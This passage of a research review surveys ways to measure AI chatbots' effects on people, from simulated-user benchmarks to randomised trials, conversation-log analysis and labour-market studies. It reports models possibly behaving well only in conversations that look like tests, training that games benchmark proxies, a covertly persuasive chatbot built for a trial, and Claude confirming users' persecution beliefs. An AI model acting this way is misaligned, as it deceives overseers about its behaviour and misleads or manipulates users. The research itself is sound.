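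The choice of judge and the weighting of the benchmarks also affect the rankings. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested, and came second. Kim and colleagues found that model judges accept errors they would make themselves, which is a good reason to repeat the scoring with a different judge. The main results count every conversation equally, so a benchmark with 149 metrics counts about ten times as much as the emotional dependence benchmark, which has 15. When every benchmark counts equally, Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding undesirable behaviour.

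On a benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every negative metric in every conversation. This looks more like a fault in the test than a fact about the models, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the scoring needs an audit before anyone attributes the score of zero to the models.

### The case for testing before release

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that evidence about people mostly arrives after the harm has happened. A developer can run simulated conversations before release, and repeat them on each new version to see what has improved or got worse. Simulations test every model on the same scenarios, whereas records of real use may differ between models. Clinicians and teachers can propose a metric without knowing how to build a benchmark, and anyone can read the transcripts that were graded.

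Conversations also reveal failures that single questions miss. A test that stopped after one exchange would have recorded Claude Sonnet 5 asking for the student's ideas. In a study that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite, 15 models performed about 39% worse on average when researchers spread the same instructions over several turns.

These are strong arguments for using such tests to find faults and compare models, but a pass rate doesn't measure an effect on people. The public website summarises each model on a "nutrition label", where GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- for "Overall Impact". *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) suggests that a parent could use the label to choose a homework helper. The parent presumably wants to know whether the child will learn, but the grade reflects how the model behaved when a simulated student pushed it. The paper calls such results "behavioral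 proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes".

ImpactBench's pass rates don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use, because its scenarios are stress tests. The total harm from a behaviour depends on how many conversations people have, how often the risky situation comes up, how often the model then fails, and how often a failure hurts someone. ImpactBench measures only the model's failure rate, and does so under unusual pressure. Suppose assistant A fails in 30% of risky conversations and assistant B in 60%. If lonely people have five times as many risky conversations with A as with B, A produces two and a half times as many failures, despite its better score.

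Even a perfect forecast for each user would miss much of the harm described in earlier sections. ImpactBench's social metrics cover one person's relationships, culture and legal position. A model could pass all of them while helping to double the submissions to a conference or rejecting the same job applicants at every firm.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Researchers have begun to check whether results from simulated users hold for real users, which is easier than checking whether they hold for long-term outcomes. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in a standard test of customer-service agents, where a language model normally plays that role. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, using the same agent.

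The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher rates, up to 77.8%, because they tended to give all the details at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their data, some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

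The automatic scoring, which checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state, also had problems. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

ImpactBench's simulated users probably err in the other direction, because they are told to persist and change tactics. The team's reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of 86 sampled conversations. So depending on its design, a simulator can make a model look better or worse than it would with real users.

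*SimulatorArena* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of simulated users. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft collected 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or document writing. They then gave simulators profiles of these people, covering traits such as background and writing style. The best simulators' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is high enough for a first comparison of many assistants, but too low to distinguish two that are nearly equal.

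Both studies concern practical tasks and people's opinions of the help they got. The participants in the customer-service study were also acting, with no real flights to change. Neither study compares a simulated lonely teenager with a real one. Such a comparison could show whether the two type similar things, but the simulated teenager has no friendships to lose, so its transcripts contain no outcome for a score to predict. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave the link between their scores and users' lives to future research, which will need trials with real users.

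### The model under test and the product people use

Most people use a model through an app, where the company adds hidden instructions, memory, filters and other tools. Benchmark researchers usually connect to the model directly through an API, an interface for programmers, as the ImpactBench team did. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API.

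The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app. Their ranking also changed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.52 between the two. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

The largest gap came from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The test uses forum posts about personal conflicts, each in two versions that reverse who is right and who is wrong, and counts how often a model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API. A regulator who relied on the API result would have badly underestimated how sycophantic the model is in the app.

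Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap between the app and the API by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests. The average absolute difference fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They can't be sure that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, so they don't know how much of the gap comes from the product built around the model. They also switched off memory and personalisation, which many users leave on.

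### When developers optimise for the score

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could feed failures on autonomy, learning and dependence back into training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an existing technique for this, in which assistants learn by trial and error from conversations with simulated users, and language models score each conversation to provide the reward. A developer could replace the scoring criteria with ImpactBench's.

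For some metrics, training a model to score better would be plainly good. A chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to keep secrets from parents, and training that stops this removes a harm whether or not the score predicts anything else. Such training is less useful when a behaviour matters mainly as a sign of something deeper. Suppose a model avoids each of the twelve undesirable behaviours in the dependence benchmark 35% of the time. Its developer trains away six habits of wording, such as pet names and talk of love, and leaves the other six behaviours unchanged. The score on those twelve metrics rises from 35% to 67.5%, higher than any of the ten real models achieved. But people who had come to rely on the chatbot because it was always available and always agreed with them would rely on it as much as before.

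Training can also produce strategies that nobody intended. A program that returned a blank reply to every message would avoid all twelve undesirable behaviours and show none of the three desirable ones. It would score 80% on the dependence benchmark, about twice the average of the real models, but would be no use to anyone in distress. Reporting desirable and undesirable behaviours separately exposes this problem, which a single overall score can hide.

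*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating an easily measured quantity as a valid measure of a complex one without evidence that it is. Optimisation makes this mistake worse because it can break a connection that used to hold between the two. For example, a model's use of pet names might once have been a fair sign that it fosters attachment, but after every developer has trained its models not to use them, their absence no longer distinguishes one model from another. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks both record and shape what models appear to be.

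Models may also detect that they are being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their conversations less obviously artificial, but couldn't determine whether the models had detected the evaluation. If training rewards good behaviour only in conversations that look like tests, a model could learn to behave well in those conversations and differently in others.

Developers can reduce these risks by keeping some scenarios out of training and by using a different simulator and judge for scoring. These precautions help against a model that has merely learned the quirks of one test, but if the definition itself is wrong, new scenarios built on the same fifteen behaviours would repeat the error. Zhou and colleagues also recommend having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks to see whether the models rank in the same order. For emotional dependence, people would have to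 use the models for long enough to become dependent, and researchers would have to collect data on their lives as well as their conversations.

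## Controlled experiments with people

Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence of how a chatbot changes people's opinions or friendships, which simulated users can't show. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to different versions of an AI system, and compare the groups afterwards.

### What random assignment buys

Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the AI system, such as a score on a loneliness scale, and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it. The system's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to use a chatbot.

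If a coin toss decides who gets the system, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. The average outcome in the group without the system therefore estimates what the other group's average would have been without it. The difference between the two averages estimates the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and the researchers can calculate a margin of error.

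Random assignment guards against existing differences between participants only when researchers compare the groups they assigned. If participants decide for themselves how long to chat, heavy and light users may have differed from the start. The result also depends on what the comparison group does. A chatbot might ease loneliness more than a diary does but less than a friend does.

### Persuasion in a paid conversation

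*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI or human partner and didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

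| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good conditions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

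The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted opinion change very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing which partners made false claims.

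In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3%.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

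### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to a political conversation and were paid for it. In daily life, people must first encounter a chatbot's message before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it. Hackenburg's experiments measure acceptance among people who were certain to receive the message.

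Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps together. They built their own chatbot app, recruited registered voters in three US states and had them use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks, paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week:

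- The *stealth* group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The *control* group had the ordinary chatbot.
- The *single-conversation* group also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end held one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, these shifts would have changed the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

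The stealth chatbot often had no natural chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had picked a topic that comes up easily when people discuss money or work. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app for all three groups, but 40% of the stealth group still never saw a mention.

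The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter them was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. These people's conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views did not change more.

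The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants answered the questions immediately after it. In the stealth group, even people who had encountered the arguments might not have seen one for days or weeks. Among those who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099. That comparison isn't randomised, but it is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

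Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that persuasion found in studies does not carry over to the real world. The trial by Velez and colleagues supports a narrower claim, because it tested only restrained hints on one issue, which a chatbot was instructed to give. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it push harder, though some users would notice. Even in this trial, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A campaign that sends AI-written texts to voters can raise an issue itself without waiting for an opening, although it needs voters to reply.

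### Companionship and reliance

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness. It randomly assigned 981 people to do one of nine versions of a daily task with GPT-4o for four weeks. The versions combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

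People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with others and depended on it more. The researchers didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, although press reports often treat this finding as the result of a randomised trial. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have chatted more. The researchers did randomise which of the nine versions people used. The paper's original text described some differences between these versions, such as slightly more loneliness after personal conversations, but the abstract of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects.

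The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that it might have fallen anyway. In that paper's own trial, some participants talked to a companion chatbot for three weeks while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social relationships.

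University of British Columbia researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a diary. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot improved students' moods more than the diary did, but had no more effect on loneliness. The result calls for some caution because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, as the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes. The review also describes other experiments in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness for up to a week, about as well as a human stranger did.

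Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's personality instead. They adjusted the internal workings of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

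At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People responded most strongly to moderately warm versions, since the warmest put some people off. After a month, the warm and cold groups had almost identical emotional and social health.

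Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The finding is evidence about how attachment develops, but it doesn't show that the attachment hurt anyone within the month.

All these trials gave people a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers instead asked 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI, some for 14 days and others for one day. The 14-day group became less lonely and spent more time with others in person.

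Taking a chatbot away from people can have an effect even if assigning them one does not. The people who gave up AI were already users, and they gave up everything they did with it, including asking questions they might otherwise have put to a colleague. Ten minutes a day of assigned conversation replaces much less. But participants also knew they had given up AI, and anyone who expects two weeks without it to be sociable may arrange to see friends or report feeling better. A medical trial can control for expectations with a placebo, but abstaining from ChatGPT has no convincing placebo.

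### When one person's use affects another

The trials above estimate how a person's own use of AI affects them. Questions about society often concern the effect of everyone using it. The two effects can differ because of interference, where one person's use changes other people's outcomes.

To write the two effects separately, let Y(z, p) be a person's outcome, where z is 1 if that person uses AI and 0 if not, and p is the share of other people who use it. Then:

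- the *individual effect* is E[Y(1, p)] − E[Y(0, p)], the difference AI makes to one person while everyone else's use stays the same;
- the *effect of universal adoption* is E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)], the difference between a world where everyone uses AI and one where nobody does.

Suppose that 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 100 interviews, so each has a 10% chance. If one of them gets help from AI, that person's chance might rise by five percentage points, to 15%. If all 1,000 get the same help, there are still only 100 interviews, so the average applicant's chance remains 10%.

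The next table extends the example to a case where an application written with AI is always 1.5 times as likely to succeed as one written without it.

| Share of applicants using AI | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Almost all | 10% | 6.7% | 10% |

A trial that gave the tool to a random half of the applicants would correctly measure a four-percentage-point advantage for those who had it, but half of that gap would come from losses in the control group, whose chances would fall from 10% to 8%. Applicants would still have a good reason to use the tool at every stage, because anyone who didn't would fall further behind.

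A real trial has the same ambiguity. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment in an online labour market with nearly half a million jobseekers. The experiment offered a random group a tool that found errors in their résumés and suggested improvements. Employers hired people in that group 8% more often. If half of the jobseekers had the tool and the number of jobs was fixed, the entire difference could come from employers hiring that half about 4% more often and the other half about 4% less often than they would have without the tool.

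Applicants who used the tool did not necessarily gain at other applicants' expense, because employers may also have hired more people or chosen better. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that employers were less satisfied with the workers they hired. They suggest that clear writing helps employers see what a candidate can do. If so, universal use of the tool might benefit employers even if it didn't benefit the average applicant.

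Economists who treat an application as a signal expect a worse result. An employer can learn something about applicants from a carefully tailored cover letter if able or keen applicants are more willing to make the effort of writing one. The employer learns much less from a letter that takes seconds to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined applications on Freelancer.com, a market for short-term work. Before language models became available, employers would pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

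These percentages come from a simulation that assumes the signal disappears completely and nothing replaces it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared freelancers before and after the same site introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. People with access to the tool got more replies, but the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether its writer got a reply fell by 51%. The letters had lost much of their value to employers, who gave more weight to past work. This shift may preserve some of the information employers need, but it puts newcomers without a record at a disadvantage.

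The résumé and cover-letter results may differ because the tools do different things. Correcting spelling leaves most of a résumé's content intact, while generating a tailored letter replaces the effort that made the letter informative.

Researchers can measure interference if they randomise whole markets as well as people. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that did this with job-search help for educated young people in France. The researchers varied the share of jobseekers offered help across 235 local areas, from none to all. The help raised people's chances of finding stable work, but partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers in the same areas who had not received it, especially where jobs were scarce. Such a trial needs many separate markets, which is hard to arrange for a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone.

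Interference can also make an individual trial understate an effect. If someone who gives up AI sees a friend more often, the friend gains company too, even if they are in the control group or outside the trial. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might partly cancel each other out, so the effect on an election could be smaller than the effect on each voter.

### How large a trial has to be

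A harm that affects few users can still affect many people. Suppose that 1% of people develop some serious problem in a year, and that using a chatbot raises the figure to 1.05%. Among a billion users, the extra 0.05% is 500,000 people. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the chatbot. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.0105, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.02029, or 0.159, and the bottom is 0.00000025. The trial needs about 636,000 people in each group, and would still miss the effect one time in five.

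The required sample size rises with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. A trial with 3,160 people in two equal groups could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 2.3%. Among a billion users, that rise would mean nearly 13 million additional cases.

Researchers can detect effects more easily by measuring something that varies in everyone, such as a depression score, than by counting rare events. For a score, the corresponding formula is *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 takes about 100 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300. With roughly 100 students in each group, the UBC trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from its chatbot. Comparing each person's later score with their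 starting score improves precision. Kirk and colleagues used starting scores and estimated the difference in emotional health between warm and cold chatbots at zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations.

That is a precise result for a psychology experiment, but a shift of 0.05 standard deviations can still matter across a large population. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score moves by that much in the harmful direction, the share beyond a threshold that 1% used to cross rises to about 1.14%, which is 1.4 million more people in a population of one billion. A shift confined to a vulnerable minority could do the same damage while barely changing the average.

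The same reasoning applies to the stealth trial. A change of one percentage point in votes is small compared with 21, but it could decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Their interval also includes zero, so even a well-funded trial with thousands of participants couldn't establish whether the effect on votes was politically important or absent.

### Models that change before the results arrive

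Some of the effects that worry people, such as losing a skill or slowly drifting apart from a friend, take years, but trials of AI companions have lasted weeks. Longer trials would capture more of the harm, but the model might be obsolete by the end. Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the leading systems of the time, because they needed access to its internal workings. In September 2026, Hackenburg's follow-up measured a lasting effect from conversations with models that were mostly out of date by then.

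Trials can be quick. Velez and colleagues finished collecting data on 1 October 2026 and published their paper on 25 November. But a quick trial can only measure effects that appear within weeks.

Another approach is to study a feature that later models will share. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, using the same scale as for the five versions tested in their trial. The scores rose over time, and the typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment in the trial. Researchers can therefore make a rough forecast for a new model without running a new trial. The forecast assumes that the same score has the same effect on people when the model is much more capable, which the trial couldn't test.

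Social media researchers have already faced these difficulties with a product that kept changing. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) describes one with more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. For three months, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. People with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

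In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues asked some users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote and others for one week. The longer break reduced political activity, mainly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout. The AI deactivation trial later followed this design.

Meta presented the first results as further evidence that its platforms' main features do not, on their own, cause harmful polarisation. Critics objected that effects on individual users do not show the effect of the platform as a whole. A person who switched to a time-ordered feed still saw posts from friends, politicians and news outlets who wrote for an audience that the algorithm selected. If the algorithm had rewarded angry posts for years, it would have affected both the users who switched and those who did not, so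 comparing the two groups could not reveal the damage.

A second dispute concerned the control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that these changes cut the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources by at least 24%. The control group's feed therefore showed less news from untrustworthy sources than normal, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues defended their results. Randomisation made the comparison fair for those three months, because the users in both groups were alike, but it couldn't make the algorithm of late 2020 representative of earlier or later versions.

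An AI company can likewise change a chatbot's hidden instructions or replace its model halfway through a trial, without telling the researchers. Velez and colleagues avoided this by running their own app, but that meant studying a product that nobody used outside the trial. The first Facebook results appeared almost three years after the experiment began. On the same timetable, a trial of GPT-4 that started when the model was released in March 2023 would have reported in early 2026.

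## Observation of AI systems in use

AI companies, payroll firms and hospitals already keep records on millions of people who use current AI products, or work alongside them, in everyday life. These records cover far more people than any trial, and often much longer periods. But because people aren't randomly assigned to use the products, researchers need other ways to estimate what would have happened without them.

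### Reading conversations in bulk

The most direct record of AI use is the log of conversations that a developer keeps. Staff have neither the time nor, in most cases, the permission to read millions of private chats, so developers have language models read them instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio for this purpose. Going by *Clio* (2024) and the later description in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), it works in four stages:

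1. A language model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out names and other personal details.
2. Software converts the notes into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar conversations together.
3. Another model writes a summary of each group. Clio drops very small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A last model checks each summary for personal details that have slipped through, and grades it for privacy from 1 to 5.

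Analysts then browse the summaries. The minimum group size protects users, but it can hide a harm that takes an unusual form and affects only a few people.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often an AI assistant weakens people's control over their own lives. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so the study mainly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these results. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated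 the rest on three scales from "none" to "severe".

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI endorses questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms a delusion or makes information up |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
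| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over significant individual decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life |

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude told them they were right and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The usual problem was that Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought, and it rarely invented things outright.

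The rate varies widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. An AI developer could therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that even a 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. But a rate this low is very sensitive to errors by the model that rates the conversations. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater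 who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the measured rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

### What happened after the chat

A log contains what people typed and what the model replied, but not what people did next. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of real consequences in the conversations. In 0.048% of them, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had typically followed Claude's advice or sent a message it had drafted, and then regretted it. Users often complained that the message "wasn't me".

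These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot, and people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. The figures also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who leaves a partner after Claude calls him "toxic" might have left anyway or heard the same from a friend. And because the study examined each conversation separately, it can't show whether 76,000 people had one bad conversation each or a much smaller group came back every day.

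User ratings are a poor substitute for the missing data on outcomes. In a separate set of conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated better than average, as were those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when users had acted and regretted it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show what happened to people's jobs, but usually not whether anyone used AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of a paper first published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied a sample of records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of the job's tasks a language model could help with, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared,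 to June 2026.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. That fall alone doesn't reveal much about AI, because the whole economy may have changed. Economists therefore often use a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. With employment in each group set to 100 at the start, the figures for young workers are:

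| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed to AI | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Difference | 0 | −21 | −21 |

If the more exposed occupations had kept pace, their figure would now be 110. The actual 89 is 19% lower, and this is the paper's headline result. In data up to July 2025, the same shortfall was 15%. (In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a 16% decline, but they calculated it differently, with an adjustment for shocks to individual firms.)

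The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally. It gives the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose that, even without AI, young workers in exposed occupations would have seen a 5% fall, while the rest would still have seen 10% growth. The expected figure would then be 95 instead of 110, and AI would account for only 6 of the 21 points.

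Several findings make AI a plausible cause. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which makes explanations that would affect everyone in those jobs less likely. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. Employers have also cut hiring but have not dismissed more young people than before.

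Other findings weaken the case:

- *Education.* Exposed occupations employ more graduates. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points, but falls to 9 after an adjustment for the share of graduates. The smaller figure is right if graduates' prospects worsened for separate reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, and then the adjustment removes part of the real effect.
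- *Earlier trends.* Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Since the peak in 2020 their relative position has fallen by about 30 points, of which 13 only reversed the boom.
- *The sample.* ADP's clients are not typical of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two agree closely for professional, information and financial firms. Some young people may also have found work at firms outside the sample.

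Some economists blame the fall in entry-level hiring on interest rates, which began to rise in the US in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that rates affect employment generally but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Another team, using data from online professional profiles, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in payroll records.

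The findings are presented as descriptive, with no claim to have measured an effect of AI. They show no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

### The Danish records

Denmark has better data for linking jobs to actual use of AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) revises a paper circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Working with the national statistics office, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of the workers' pay and hours up to December 2024.

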